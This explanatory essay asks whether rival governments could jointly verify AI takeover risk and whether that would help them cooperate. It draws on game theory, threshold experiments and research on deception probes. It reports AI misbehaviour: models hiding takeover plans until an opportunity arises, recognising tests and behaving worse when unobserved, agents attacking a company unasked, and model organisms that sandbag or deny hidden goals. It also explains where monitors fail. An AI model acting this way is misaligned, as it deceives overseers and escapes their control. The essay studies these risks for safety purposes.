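# Mutual Verification of AI Risk: Would Detecting Dangerous AI Planning Help Rival Governments Cooperate?

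## What is the argument for verifying AI risk together?

Mutual verification of AI risk is the idea that rival governments could jointly determine whether an advanced AI system is dangerous, and that a shared finding of danger would make it easier for them to agree on restraint. Most writers on the subject have the United States and China in mind. They are concerned with loss of control, meaning an AI system that works against the people who run it. Much of the argument depends on distinguishing this from misuse, in which a criminal or an army uses an obedient system to do harm.

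Carl Shulman, a researcher who has thought about catastrophic risk from AI since the 2000s, set out the idea in a June 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He began with what governments stand to gain. He expected an "intelligence explosion", a period when AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems and progress becomes extremely fast. He thought competition was the only reason anyone could have to rush through it in a few months. If taking one to three years instead would avert a 10% risk of catastrophe, he argued, every government should want to take the time, since AI could overthrow any of them.

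Governments might fail to strike such an obvious bargain, Shulman said, first because they may not notice the danger. A real risk is especially easy to argue away when it will probably never materialise, and he put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five. He pointed out that climate scientists needed decades to pin down human-caused warming, and that governments have still done less about it than they should.

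Suppose researchers could read an AI's motives and found that GPT-6, which did not yet exist in 2023, was "planning to takeover the world if it ever gets the chance". Shulman thought this finding would be enormously valuable for governments to coordinate around. Each government would take the danger more seriously and would have reason to expect its rival to do the same. A government can't read its rival's mind, and assurances are easy to give, but it can often see the situation its rival faces. Patel compared this with the familiar idea that war is most likely when one side is serious and the other thinks it is bluffing. Rivals would have little reason to suspect a bluff when a government says it doesn't want an AI to overthrow it.

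This works because an AI that plans to overpower its operators is a danger to the government that runs it. That government would want to keep a better missile even if a rival's spies found out about it, but it has its own reason to stop such an AI. Both governments want to stay in power, so they share an interest in detecting these plans even if they agree on nothing else.

Officials in Beijing could accept everything found about one American model, however, and conclude that American engineers are careless. The finding would worry both governments only if the fault lay in something that both countries' developers share. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, gives some reason to think it does in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He observes that AI systems across the industry broadly share training methods, and that those methods may fail in a correlated way.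 He wasn't writing about China in particular, and a careful rival would presumably want to repeat the test on its own models.

Shulman suggested that, besides trying to read a model's thoughts, researchers could test for dangerous behaviour on a small scale, for instance by giving a model the chance to seize the channel through which it receives its reward and seeing whether it still acts friendly. He also warned that as developers suppress the bad behaviour, it will appear in fewer and fewer tests, until the remaining risk looks like 1% or 0.1% and people treat it as zero. Cooperation that began with an alarming finding might therefore not last.

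### What an inspector would look for

Developers build a modern AI model by setting up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, and running an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts them to earn a better score. They do not write the model's goals in by hand. The resulting model usually does what the developers wanted. A *misaligned* AI pursues goals they did not intend.

Misalignment can be harmless or merely annoying. The worrying case is *dangerous planning*, an AI's intention to deceive or overpower the people in charge of it. The AI may intend to act only if it gets an opportunity, as in Shulman's example. A model that would take over if it got the chance might work diligently for years without getting one.

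If such an intention exists, it must be somewhere in the model's *internals*, which are its weights and the numbers it uses them to compute between input and output. *Interpretability* is the study of what those numbers represent and how they produce the model's behaviour. For example, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to pick out one property of the internals, such as whether the model is being deceptive. To do this, an inspector needs *white-box access*, which is permission to examine the internals, whereas an ordinary user sees only the model's answers.

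Shulman gave Patel a reason to expect that a plotting model would contain evidence of its plan. A model that is biding its time needs some way to tell a real opportunity from a trap set by its developers, such as checking whether the information it receives is consistent. So it has to represent both the plan and the test for when to act on it, at least some of the time. Shulman thought it more plausible that a system engaged in an elaborate plot would know what it was doing, though he allowed for a kind of doublethink, in which a model plants a flaw in code while representing its purpose to itself as something else.

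### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

Developers learn a lot from watching what a model does. But training rewards the appearance of friendliness and honesty, so a model with hostile goals has every reason to appear friendly and honest. The only test that would settle whether a model has such goals is to give it a real chance to take over, but that test is too dangerous to run. Developers have to rely on simulated opportunities instead, and a capable model may recognise that they aren't real.

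This has already begun to happen. Amodei reports that Anthropic's staff found that their model Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified some alignment tests as tests. In a separate experiment, the company's interpretability researchers altered a test model's internals to make it believe it was not being evaluated, and it behaved worse. Behaving worse is far less serious than plotting a coup, but the experiment shows that a model may act differently when it believes it is unobserved, and that researchers can expose the difference by altering its internals.

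Some arithmetic helps. Suppose an inspector starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Safe models pass the behavioural tests 99% of the time. Dangerous ones, which can usually spot a test, pass 95% of the time. The model passes. By Bayes' rule the inspector should multiply the prior odds, 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, by the ratio of the two pass rates:

0.25 × (0.95 / 0.99) ≈ 0.24

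After a passed test, the probability that the model is dangerous is about 19%, down from 20%, so the inspector has learned almost nothing. A failed test would have raised it to about 56%, but a competent deceiver seldom fails. Suppose instead that a reading of the model's internals flags 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A flag raises the odds to 0.25 × (0.80 / 0.05) = 4, which is a probability of 80%, while a clean reading lowers the probability to about 5%.

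These numbers are invented, and only evidence can show whether any real instrument comes close to them. But a test is informative only to the extent that safe and dangerous models score differently on it, and a deceptive model tries to behave like a safe one. The difference may be harder to hide in the model's internals. Amodei compares the situation to a clockwork watch that ticks normally but will break down next month, so its owner has to open the case to get any warning.

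### Knowing the danger and policing the deal

"Verification" has two meanings in this debate. *Risk verification* means establishing whether an AI system is dangerous, in a way that satisfies more than one government. *Compliance verification* means establishing whether a government is keeping its agreements.

Governments could easily verify that an AI model is dangerous without being able to verify each other's compliance with an agreement, or the reverse. Washington and Beijing might both be certain that a particular model plans a takeover, yet neither might know whether the other is secretly training its successor. Inspectors could also enforce a cap on training without assessing what a given model intends. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale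 of AI training and ban dangerous lines of research. Verification is central to their plan because the parties don't trust each other, and inspectors would check that each party complies with these limits.

Shulman's argument is about verifying risk. The discovery he imagines would give both governments a reason to want a deal and some confidence that the other wants one. Once they had a deal, they would also need to verify that each was complying. Shulman acknowledged this, saying that with more time governments could set up mutual transparency, so that each sees the other taking the agreed measures and can respond in kind if it stops. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed the same order ahead of a US-China dialogue planned for September 2026. It said the two governments should first share their concerns about losing control of AI, and then begin to discuss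 steps to moderate its speed.

Outside evaluators could help verify both compliance and risk. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that AI companies give them permanent, employee-like access, somewhat as bank supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff. They would check that a company follows the safety practices it claims to follow and help assess whether its models are aligned. Amodei committed Anthropic to this alone. Beijing would learn something from evaluators inside an American company only if it had reason to believe them.

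### Amodei's version

Amodei had reached an idea similar to Shulman's, but from a more pessimistic starting point. In early 2025, soon after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, he told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that Western companies can all be put under the same law, so a firm that takes precautions can know that its competitors must take them too. He said no such law binds the United States and China, which live in "Hobbesian international anarchy". If they are evenly matched, he argued, both will rationally keep pushing ahead because the technology has so much economic and military value.

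The only thing he could think of that might change this was a truly convincing demonstration that AI systems posed an imminent danger to civilisation, and he did not believe anyone had one. The existing arguments worried him enough to fund research on them, but they were nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers give up or pause the technology. Without such evidence, he could imagine agreements that made things perhaps 10% safer, which he thought well worth having. He told the people who wanted a pause, "Your number one task should be to develop that evidence."

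Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay of the same year, explained why the evidence was so hard to get. Researchers who look inside a model see billions of numbers and mostly can't tell what they are doing. They therefore can't catch a model thinking deceitful or power-hungry thoughts, and have to rely on theoretical arguments that some people find thoroughly compelling and others find laughable. He sympathised with both groups. Asking the model is not much help when the question is whether it is deceitful. He considered interpretability the most likely source of "smoking gun" evidence. Even with such evidence, he rated a slowdown "just barely possible", and he was talking about companies within democratic countries, where a shared law is at least an option.

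Events have since borne out only part of this. By June 2026, Amodei was calling the evidence of AI's risks undeniable in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, but he meant mainly the ability of new models to break into computer systems. He expected serious risks from autonomous AI to follow, perhaps soon. In September he called for slowing the pace of development because AI had begun to speed up its own improvement and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to target. Both reasons concern what AI systems did, so the evidence that persuaded him did not depend on anyone first finding a hidden plan in a model's internals. But conduct is also easier to explain away. Amodei conceded that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, and that observers could blame it on one company's failure.

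His view of cooperation has shifted less than his view of the danger. In January 2026 Amodei could not see how anyone would convince authoritarian countries to stop, given the value of the technology and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a promise. In September he made coordination with such governments the third step of his plan, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, and welcomes a new hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. He still considers a stop or a pause infeasible, and undesirable too. (He also runs one of the companies that a pause would halt.)

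Shulman and Amodei agree that strong evidence could change what governments do, but they disagree about how much. Shulman expects it to increase trust as well as fear, so that a government that sees the danger also becomes more confident in its rival. Amodei says little about the effect on trust. He thinks the evidence must be overwhelming enough to outweigh the incentive to race, and his remaining doubts are mostly about enforcement, which examining a model cannot provide.

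### The chain of premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some advanced AI systems are, or will be, dangerous to the governments that host them.
2. Researchers can detect this before the systems act.
3. Both governments believe the finding.
4. Once they believe it, both prefer mutual restraint to racing.
5. Each can check that the other is keeping to the agreement.

The conclusion requires all of these premises. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole chain about 17%. This estimate is a little harsh on Shulman, who did not claim that any premise has to hold completely. In his view, any reduction in uncertainty helps somewhat, and a partial agreement that gains a year is worth having.

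Shulman wanted research that would show low risk where the risk is low as much as research that would show high risk where it is high, so verification would not have failed if the danger turned out not to be real. Governments that learned they had little to fear would lose little by failing to cooperate. The serious failures are those where the danger is real but a later step goes wrong. Researchers might miss the danger, or they might find it and have the rival dismiss their report as a trick to slow it down. A government could also accept the finding in full and still press on if it expected its rival to do the same.

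## Why would shared evidence change what rival governments do?

A government that accepts that AI is dangerous still has to guess what its rival will do. If the rival is going to race anyway, holding back may only mean losing. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers two simple models of this problem. The effect of shared evidence depends largely on which model fits the AI race.

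In a single round of the *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two rational players both defect, even though both would prefer mutual cooperation. Trust doesn't help, because a player who is certain that the other will cooperate still does better by defecting.

In an *assurance game*, each side prefers to cooperate if it is confident enough that the other will. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) illustrates this with Rousseau's stag hunt. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch the stag. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats rabbit and the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, but none will stay unless he thinks the others will. He may doubt them because one of them might misunderstand the situation, lose his self-control when a rabbit goes by, or suspect another hunter. Voicing that suspicion makes cooperation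 harder, because it gives the others a reason to expect the speaker to leave.

Governments can overlook the cooperative outcome. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if it built and Russia did not, would be "much worse off" if only Russia built, and would merely waste its money if both did. The memorandum therefore favoured building. Jervis notes that it never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

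In these terms, Shulman's claim is that strong evidence of danger could turn an AI race from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game and also provide some of the assurance.

### A worked example

Suppose two governments, A and B, each choose between taking care and racing. The numbers here are invented for illustration. If both take care, each gets 50. If either races, a catastrophe follows with probability p and leaves both with −100. If there is no catastrophe, a lone racer gets 100 and the careful government gets 0, while two racers get 50 each.

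A's average payoff in each case, with its value at a low and a high level of risk, is:

| Outcome | A's payoff | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A races, B takes care | 100 − 200p | 80 | 0 |
| Both race | 50 − 150p | 35 | −25 |
| A takes care, B races | −100p | −10 | −50 |

Suppose A expects B to take care. A then gets 50 by taking care and 100 − 200p by racing, and the two are equal at p = 0.25. When p is lower, A does better by racing. Because A also does better by racing if B races, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When p is higher, A does better by taking care if B does, and the payoffs have the same order as in the stag hunt.

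Suppose instead that A expects B to race. Racing then beats care by 50(1 − p), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. Even at p = 0.9, A should race if it is sure that B will, because B's racing already creates the risk and A's restraint would not reduce it.

In practice A will not be sure either way. If q is the probability A gives to B taking care, then A should take care when

50q − 100p(1 − q) ≥ (100 − 200p)q + (50 − 150p)(1 − q),

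which simplifies to

q ≥ (1 − p) / (3p).

The more dangerous the race, the less A has to trust B before restraint becomes the better choice. A has to be 78% confident in B at p = 0.3, 50% at p = 0.4, and 33% at p = 0.5.

Shulman told Patel that evidence of danger would be "doubly beneficial", and the formula shows both benefits. Suppose A believes that p is 0.3 and that B has a 30% chance of taking care. A would need that chance to be 78%, so it races. Then A's researchers find strong evidence that raises its estimate of p to 0.5. The trust A needs drops to 33%, but A still has only 30%, so it still races. If B has seen the same evidence, though, A has good reason to think that B's calculation has changed too. If A's confidence in B rises to, say, 60%, A will take care.

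In the example, Shulman's claim that averting a 10% risk of disaster is well worth a delay of a year or more holds for the two governments together, but not for each one separately. At p = 0.1, they get 50 each if both take care and 35 each if both race, but either would get 80 by racing alone, so neither can be relied on to hold back. For a single choice, his conclusion applies to each government only if it fears the catastrophe more than the example assumes. If the catastrophe leaves each side with −L instead of −100, the dividing line moves from 0.25 to 50/(100 + L). A government for which L is 400 will prefer mutual care once the risk reaches 10%. So evidence about how bad a takeover would be can have some of the same effect as evidence about how likely it is.

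### Why both sides have to know

Suppose A has excellent evidence and believes that p is 0.5, but knows that B puts it at 0.1. At 0.1, B does better by racing no matter what A does, so A can be certain that B will race. A then expects −50 if it takes care and −25 if it races, so it races, even though it believes this gives both countries an even chance of catastrophe. Better research in A's own laboratories would not change its decision.

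Both governments may have the evidence and still race. Suppose B's spies have copied A's evidence without A's knowledge. Both now believe that p is 0.5. But A still thinks that B is complacent and will race, so A races. B knows how the situation looks to A, expects A to race, and races too. Both would rather take care, but they race because A doesn't know that B has seen the evidence.

They lack *common knowledge*, a fact that each side knows, knows the other knows, and so on. A secret briefing seldom creates it. If A and B run the same test in the same room, and neither suspects the other of rigging it, each sees the result and sees the other see it. Governments never reach certainty at every one of these levels, but the example doesn't require it. At p = 0.5, it is enough for each to be one-third confident that the other has seen the evidence, will act on it, and is at least as confident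 in return.

Even when the danger is common knowledge, two governments may still race, because each does best by matching what it expects the other to do. If each expects the other to race, both will. They therefore have to talk, but a promise to take care doesn't prove that a government intends to keep it. At p = 0.5, a government that meant to race would get 0 if its promises persuaded its rival to hold back and −25 if they failed, so it would promise care too. A shared finding removes the motive for breaking these promises, since a government that expects its rival to take care would rather do the same.

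### Rivals who are not alike

The example assumes that the two governments are equally strong, have the same things at stake and face one shared risk, and the answer depends on each of these assumptions.

Suppose that A is so far ahead that it will win any race it enters. The 0.25 line doesn't move, but if A holds back while B races, A now gives up a certain victory rather than the half share an equal would lose. At p = 0.5, A needs 50% confidence in B, up from 33%. A longer lead can have the opposite effect. If A could pause and still finish first, B's cheating would do it little harm, and A could risk being the first to hold back. Jervis makes this point about states in general: those that can survive being cheated have time to wait and see. In his example, opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought America's margin of safety was big enough to survive a Soviet lead,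 while advocates foresaw catastrophe if the Soviets got the bomb first. The two sides disagreed about how much harm falling behind would do, and so about whether America could risk restraint.

B should be easier to persuade, because it gains nothing by entering a race it is sure to lose. It may still demand concessions. Jervis warns that a side with little choice but to cooperate gives its partner a reason to threaten defection unless the partner gets something extra. If an American government announced that it was terrified of its own AI, Beijing might demand an end to export controls in exchange for a pause.

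If equal rivals each fear the other's victory as much as catastrophe, losing the race is also worth −100. A race between them then averages 0 if no catastrophe happens, and a careful government facing a racer gets −100 for certain. The confidence it needs rises to 50% at p = 0.5 and 67% at p = 0.4. Evidence about AI still helps such a government, but less, because it considers losing to a racing rival as bad as catastrophe.

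The example assumes one shared risk, so a second racer adds no danger. This assumption is the least obvious one and may matter most. If each racer instead brings its own independent risk p, two racers cause a catastrophe with probability 1 − (1 − p)². Above p = 1/3, care is then the better choice for each government whatever the other does, so neither needs to trust the other. But this is in some tension with the rest of Shulman's argument, which depends on both countries' models sharing the same faults. To the extent that they do, the risks are not independent, and each government can reason that its own racing adds little danger.

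### The security dilemma and the problem of trust

So far A's doubts about B have been mostly doubts about what B believes. A may also wonder what B wants.

International relations scholars study this as the *security dilemma*, in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Jervis's example is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet to protect its shipping lanes, but any such fleet could also threaten Germany's trade and colonies. The British saw Germany's new ships as a threat and often overlooked how their own ships looked to Germany. A government that fails to see the dilemma treats its rival's alarm as a sign of guilt. When the US Senate considered the treaty that created NATO in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that any nation objecting to it should remember that the guilty flee when nobody is pursuing them.

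Advanced AI fits this pattern well. A programme that Washington sees as insurance against Chinese domination would give Beijing good reason to speed up, even if neither wanted to dominate anyone. But Jervis also points out that British leaders who had learned to worry about such spirals mistook Hitler for an insecure man with limited grievances. A government therefore can't solve the problem by always assuming that its rival means no harm.

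Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, asked how states that start out suspicious might learn about each other. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe his model. Each state is either benign, meaning it would rather return cooperation than exploit it, or hostile, meaning the reverse. It knows its own type but not its rival's. Kydd defines trust as the probability a state assigns to its rival being benign. The two states play two rounds, and the stakes of the first can be set lower or higher than those of the second.

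Whether cooperation in that first round shows good intentions depends on how much is at stake. If very little is at stake, a hostile state will cooperate too, hoping to lure its rival into a bigger mistake later. If a great deal is at stake, even a benign state won't take the chance. In between is a range where benign states cooperate and hostile ones don't, because cooperating means giving up the gain from exploiting the other side, which only a hostile state wants. Cooperation in this range is therefore evidence of good intentions. Kydd concluded that such a range exists however little the two states trust each other at first, though states with less trust have to start smaller.

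Yoder and Haynes tested this at Purdue University on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. They paired the participants at random, gave each the payoffs of a benign or a hostile player, and told them the chance that their partner was benign, which was a third, a half or two thirds. The basic mechanism worked. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the opening stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest, and pairs of benign players cooperated most in the second round when the opening stakes were moderate. But benign pairs cooperated much less than the model predicts, and when trust started low, they ended up in needless conflict 60–80% of the time even at moderate stakes. Undergraduates playing for a dollar may not behave like national leaders, but low trust was a serious obstacle even though the experiment gave the theory favourable conditions,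 and Washington and Beijing would not start with high trust.

Shared evidence of danger can also change what a hostile government prefers. Suppose B is greedy and values winning alone at 200 instead of 100. It will exploit a careful rival when p is 0.3, but once p passes 0.5 it would rather take care alongside a careful rival. In Kydd's terms, B has gone from hostile to benign. It values winning as much as before, but trying to win alone has become too dangerous. This is why it helps A to see the situation B faces. However, A can't see how much B values winning, and the greedier A thinks B is, the more alarming the evidence has to be before A can rely on it.

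### Repeating the game

Shulman also pointed out that governments choose more than once. Given time, he said, they could play iterated *tit for tat*, in which each side starts by cooperating and then copies the other's last move.

Repetition can rescue cooperation even where the danger is too small to do so by itself. Take p = 0.1, which makes a single round a prisoner's dilemma. While both take care, A gets 50 a round. If it races it gets 80 once, and if it goes on racing, B answers in kind and A gets 35 a round after that. So A gains 30 immediately and loses 15 in every later round. With two later rounds it would only break even, so it does better by keeping the bargain if it expects more than two. (This ignores the chance that a catastrophe ends the game, which would make cheating look worse still.)

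This matters because restraint may fade as safety work lowers the risk, a problem Shulman raised. In the one-shot example, two governments that began cooperating at p = 0.5 and cut the risk to 0.2 would have no reason to continue, even though racing would still leave both worse off. Only the prospect of later rounds can keep them cooperating.

Rival governments may not have many rounds in which to respond to each other's actions. If one government could use a few months of rapid AI progress to gain a permanent lead, its rival would have no later chance to punish it. Shulman answers that slowing down would give governments time to set up mutual transparency. This is fair but somewhat circular, because the governments need enough trust to slow down before they have the rounds that would sustain that trust.

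A deal is easier to start if it is divided into a series of small exchanges. Jervis recommends this because each side can see whether the other has cooperated and loses little if it hasn't. Each side also gains little by cheating on one small step, compared with the value of continuing. He thinks inspection helps for similar reasons: it relieves immediate worries and gives warning of trouble, though it cannot guarantee that the other side will stay friendly. Tit for tat also depends on some way of observing the other side, because a government can't copy a move it didn't see. Two governments might begin by each delaying one training run for a month. Kydd's result suggests that the first step can't be too small, because the other side would learn nothing from a concession that required no sacrifice.

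### What people do when the danger is real money

Nobody can run this experiment on governments, but economists have run a similar one with students. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested whether fear of a shared disaster makes people cooperate. They recruited 400 students at the University of Magdeburg and split them into groups of ten, with ten groups playing each of four versions of a game.

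Each player could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution. Everybody saw the proposals and pledges, but none were binding. The experimenters didn't tell the players that the game was related to climate change.

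In the simplest version, players knew the threshold was 150 chips. Eight of the ten groups avoided disaster, and in each of the other two a single player broke a pledge. In another version, players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, and all ten groups avoided disaster. When the threshold itself was uncertain, somewhere between 100 and 200 chips, all 20 groups ended in disaster, whether the loss was fixed or uncertain. Sixteen of them had bought so few chips that disaster was guaranteed, and the other four had left its probability at 80% or more.

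If everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and the other nine players have bought 15 chips each, the tenth player can spend €6 on 15 chips and save €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip has at best a 1% chance of being the one that reaches it. That chip costs €1 once the cheaper ones are gone and returns about €0.20 on average, so each player is better off leaving the buying to the others, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

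When the threshold was known, 98% of players contributed at least what they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, 75–82% contributed less than they had pledged. In a questionnaire, Barrett and Dannenberg found that players trusted each other more when the threshold was known, because they could see that the others had a strong incentive to be trustworthy. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for Shulman's second benefit, since seeing the danger that strangers faced made people more confident in them.

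How precisely does a group have to know the threshold? Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, used the same game with narrower ranges, and reported on 500 students. Their theory predicted that cooperation would collapse once the range was wider than about 16 chips. With a range of 145 to 155, four groups in ten made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escape. With a range of 140 to 160, no group escaped. (The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012 exactly, and are probably the same groups counted again, not a replication.)

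These results are partly encouraging for Shulman and partly worrying. The invented example gave governments only two options, and "care" meant the same thing to both. Real governments would have to decide how large a model to train or how long to wait, and even if they found that GPT-6 was plotting a takeover, they would not know how much restraint was enough. If nobody knows whether the danger begins with this year's models or those of two years from now, each government can hope that one more training run will be harmless. The experiments suggest that a vague threshold may be nearly as bad as no agreement, even among people who all accept that a threshold exists.

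Uncertainty about the harm may still matter. The players who faced an uncertain loss knew that it would be at least €10. No version of the game included players who doubted that the disaster was real, or who had seen different evidence from everyone else. A joint test of an AI would have to resolve both kinds of disagreement. The game also had ten players instead of two, with no history of rivalry, and they couldn't win anything by beating each other.

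Evidence about AI would also reach governments after years of competition, whereas Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew from the start how uncertain the threshold was. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested what happens when information about the threshold arrives midway. They put 240 people in groups of six, gave each player $40 and had them contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If a group fell short of the threshold, its members lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. The rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these received an unexpected warning in the sixth round that narrowed the range.

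Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 42% for groups that didn't know it and got no warning. A vague warning, which narrowed the range to between $84 and $156, left the chance at 38%. A precise one, which narrowed it to between $108 and $132, raised the chance to 61%. With only ten groups in each condition, that improvement was not statistically significant, though groups did contribute significantly more after the precise warning than groups that got none. So late evidence can shift people who have settled into a bad pattern, if it is precise enough. Even then, most aimed for the middle of the range. About $2 more from each player would have made the average group completely safe, but only two of the ten groups contributed enough to be.

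## How well can an AI's plans be read from its internals?

In the threshold games, the experimenters made up the danger and told the players about it. Governments would have to learn about a dangerous AI from someone who had examined it, and the examiner's chances of detecting the danger depend on what form it takes. A lie that the model is telling at that moment is the easiest to detect. A standing goal is harder: the model might steer customers towards one company's products in every relevant conversation, and deny it when asked. A conditional plan, which the model will carry out only if an opportunity arises, is the hardest to detect, and Shulman's argument depends on detecting such plans. Researchers have mostly tested their methods on lies, sometimes on standing goals, and hardly ever on conditional plans.

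### How a probe works

As a model processes text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, usually thousands long, for every token (a word or piece of a word). A linear probe is a formula that turns these numbers, called activations, into a single score for deception. Much of the later work builds on a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) described in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) described the method for building that probe and rebuilt it in *Did you lie?*, a study from Britain's AI Security Institute.

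The researchers start with examples labelled honest or dishonest. In one honest example, from *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), they tell the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, then give it the words "The blue whale is the". In the matching dishonest example, they change the instruction but keep those words. Because they cut off the end of each statement, the two versions differ only in the instruction. They record the model's activations over the last five tokens of each version.

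Next they fit the probe. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, finds a weight for every activation so that the weighted sum comes out high for the dishonest examples and low for the honest ones:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

Here each h is an activation, each w is its weight, and b is a constant. Suppose there were only three activations, with weights 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and b were zero. An example with activations 1.2, −0.5 and 2.0 would score 0.6 − 0.5 + 1.6 = 1.7. One with activations 0.4, −0.9 and 0.3 would score 0.2 − 0.9 + 0.24 = −0.46, so the probe scores the first as more deceptive.

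To judge a new answer, the researchers compute the probe's score at each token and take the average. They call the answer deceptive if its average exceeds a threshold, which they set so that only 1% of a large set of ordinary, harmless answers exceed it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced the probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, using only the activations after the 22nd layer.

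### How to read the scores

The *detection rate* is the share of deceptive answers that the probe flags, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of honest answers that it flags. Suppose four deceptive answers score 9, 8, 6 and 3, and five honest ones score 7, 4, 2, 1 and 0. With the threshold at 5, the probe flags three of the four deceptive answers (a detection rate of 75%) and one of the five honest ones (a false alarm rate of 20%). Raising the threshold to 7.5 removes the false alarm but lowers the detection rate to 50%.

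Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a single number that doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive answer scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. In the example, the deceptive answer scores higher in 17 of the 20 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1.

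A probe with a high AUROC can still have a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed, because a few honest answers with very high scores are enough to push the threshold above most of the lies. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on AI agents that behaved deceptively under pressure. Its probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases when the threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set to flag 1%.

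Strict thresholds matter because deception is presumably rare. If a model considers a dangerous plan in one conversation out of 100,000, even a probe that catches every case would produce about 1,000 false alarms for each real one if its false alarm rate were 1%.

### Catching a lie as the model tells it

Shulman cited Burns and colleagues (2022) as early evidence that it might be possible to read this kind of information from a model's internals. They looked for a direction in language models' activations that separates true statements from false ones, without using labels. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe for deception caught at least 96% of deceptive answers with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

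Even a 73.2% detection rate would be very useful. An inspector who thought an answer had a 20% chance of being a lie would raise that estimate to 95% if the probe flagged the answer, and lower it to about 6% if it didn't. This assumes the probe works as well on the model being inspected as it did in the experiment, where the lies were fairly artificial. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that receives a tip, may trade on it against company policy, and then must answer its boss's questions about what it knew.

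A probe may also pick up something that merely accompanies lying, such as a writing style. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tested this on Google's Gemma 3 models. Its probes, when trained on text in many styles, reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on styles they had not seen, so the activations seem to carry information about deception beyond style.

The best results so far come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), by the research group FAR.AI. The researchers assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which contained a *knowing falsehood*, a statement the model makes but believes to be false. For nearly all of these statements, the transcript or common knowledge was enough to establish that they were false. The researchers also replaced the simple weighted sum with larger probes that combine activations from six layers and many tokens.

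They then tried these probes on agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Each agent had an ordinary job, and some also had instructions to complete a second task that the user didn't know about. After each action, the researchers added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", supplied the answers "No" and "Yes" in turn, and compared the probe's scores. On one set of scenarios, the best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was larger at a strict threshold with 1% false alarms, where the best probe for Qwen3.5-397B, a large Chinese model, caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotaging steps than a text monitor did. Monitors that also read an agent's written reasoning are stronger than the ones in this comparison, but Hollinsworth and colleagues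 expect that reasoning to become less informative in future models.

This is real progress on catching deception while it happens. A government worried about sabotage by AI agents could use such a probe today, and it costs much less to run than having a second large model read everything. But the experimenters had told the agents to commit sabotage, so the agents weren't pursuing goals of their own.

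The choice of which model to probe also matters. *AgentDecept* ran transcripts from Google's Gemini through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed the second model's activations. This can work when a careful reader could spot the lie in the transcript, but it can't reveal information that exists only inside Gemini.

### Finding a goal the model denies

A transcript may not reveal a hidden goal, because a model with a secret objective can output the same denial as a model without one. To study this problem, researchers build "model organisms", which are models they train to have the flaw they want to detect.

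Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms, based on two versions of Alibaba's Qwen with 27 billion weights. One promoted itself over competing models, another invented academic citations when asked about AI safety, and a third deliberately did badly at mathematics questions in English. Another assumed that the user was a woman. It used feminine forms when translating a sentence about going to the bakery into French, but when asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

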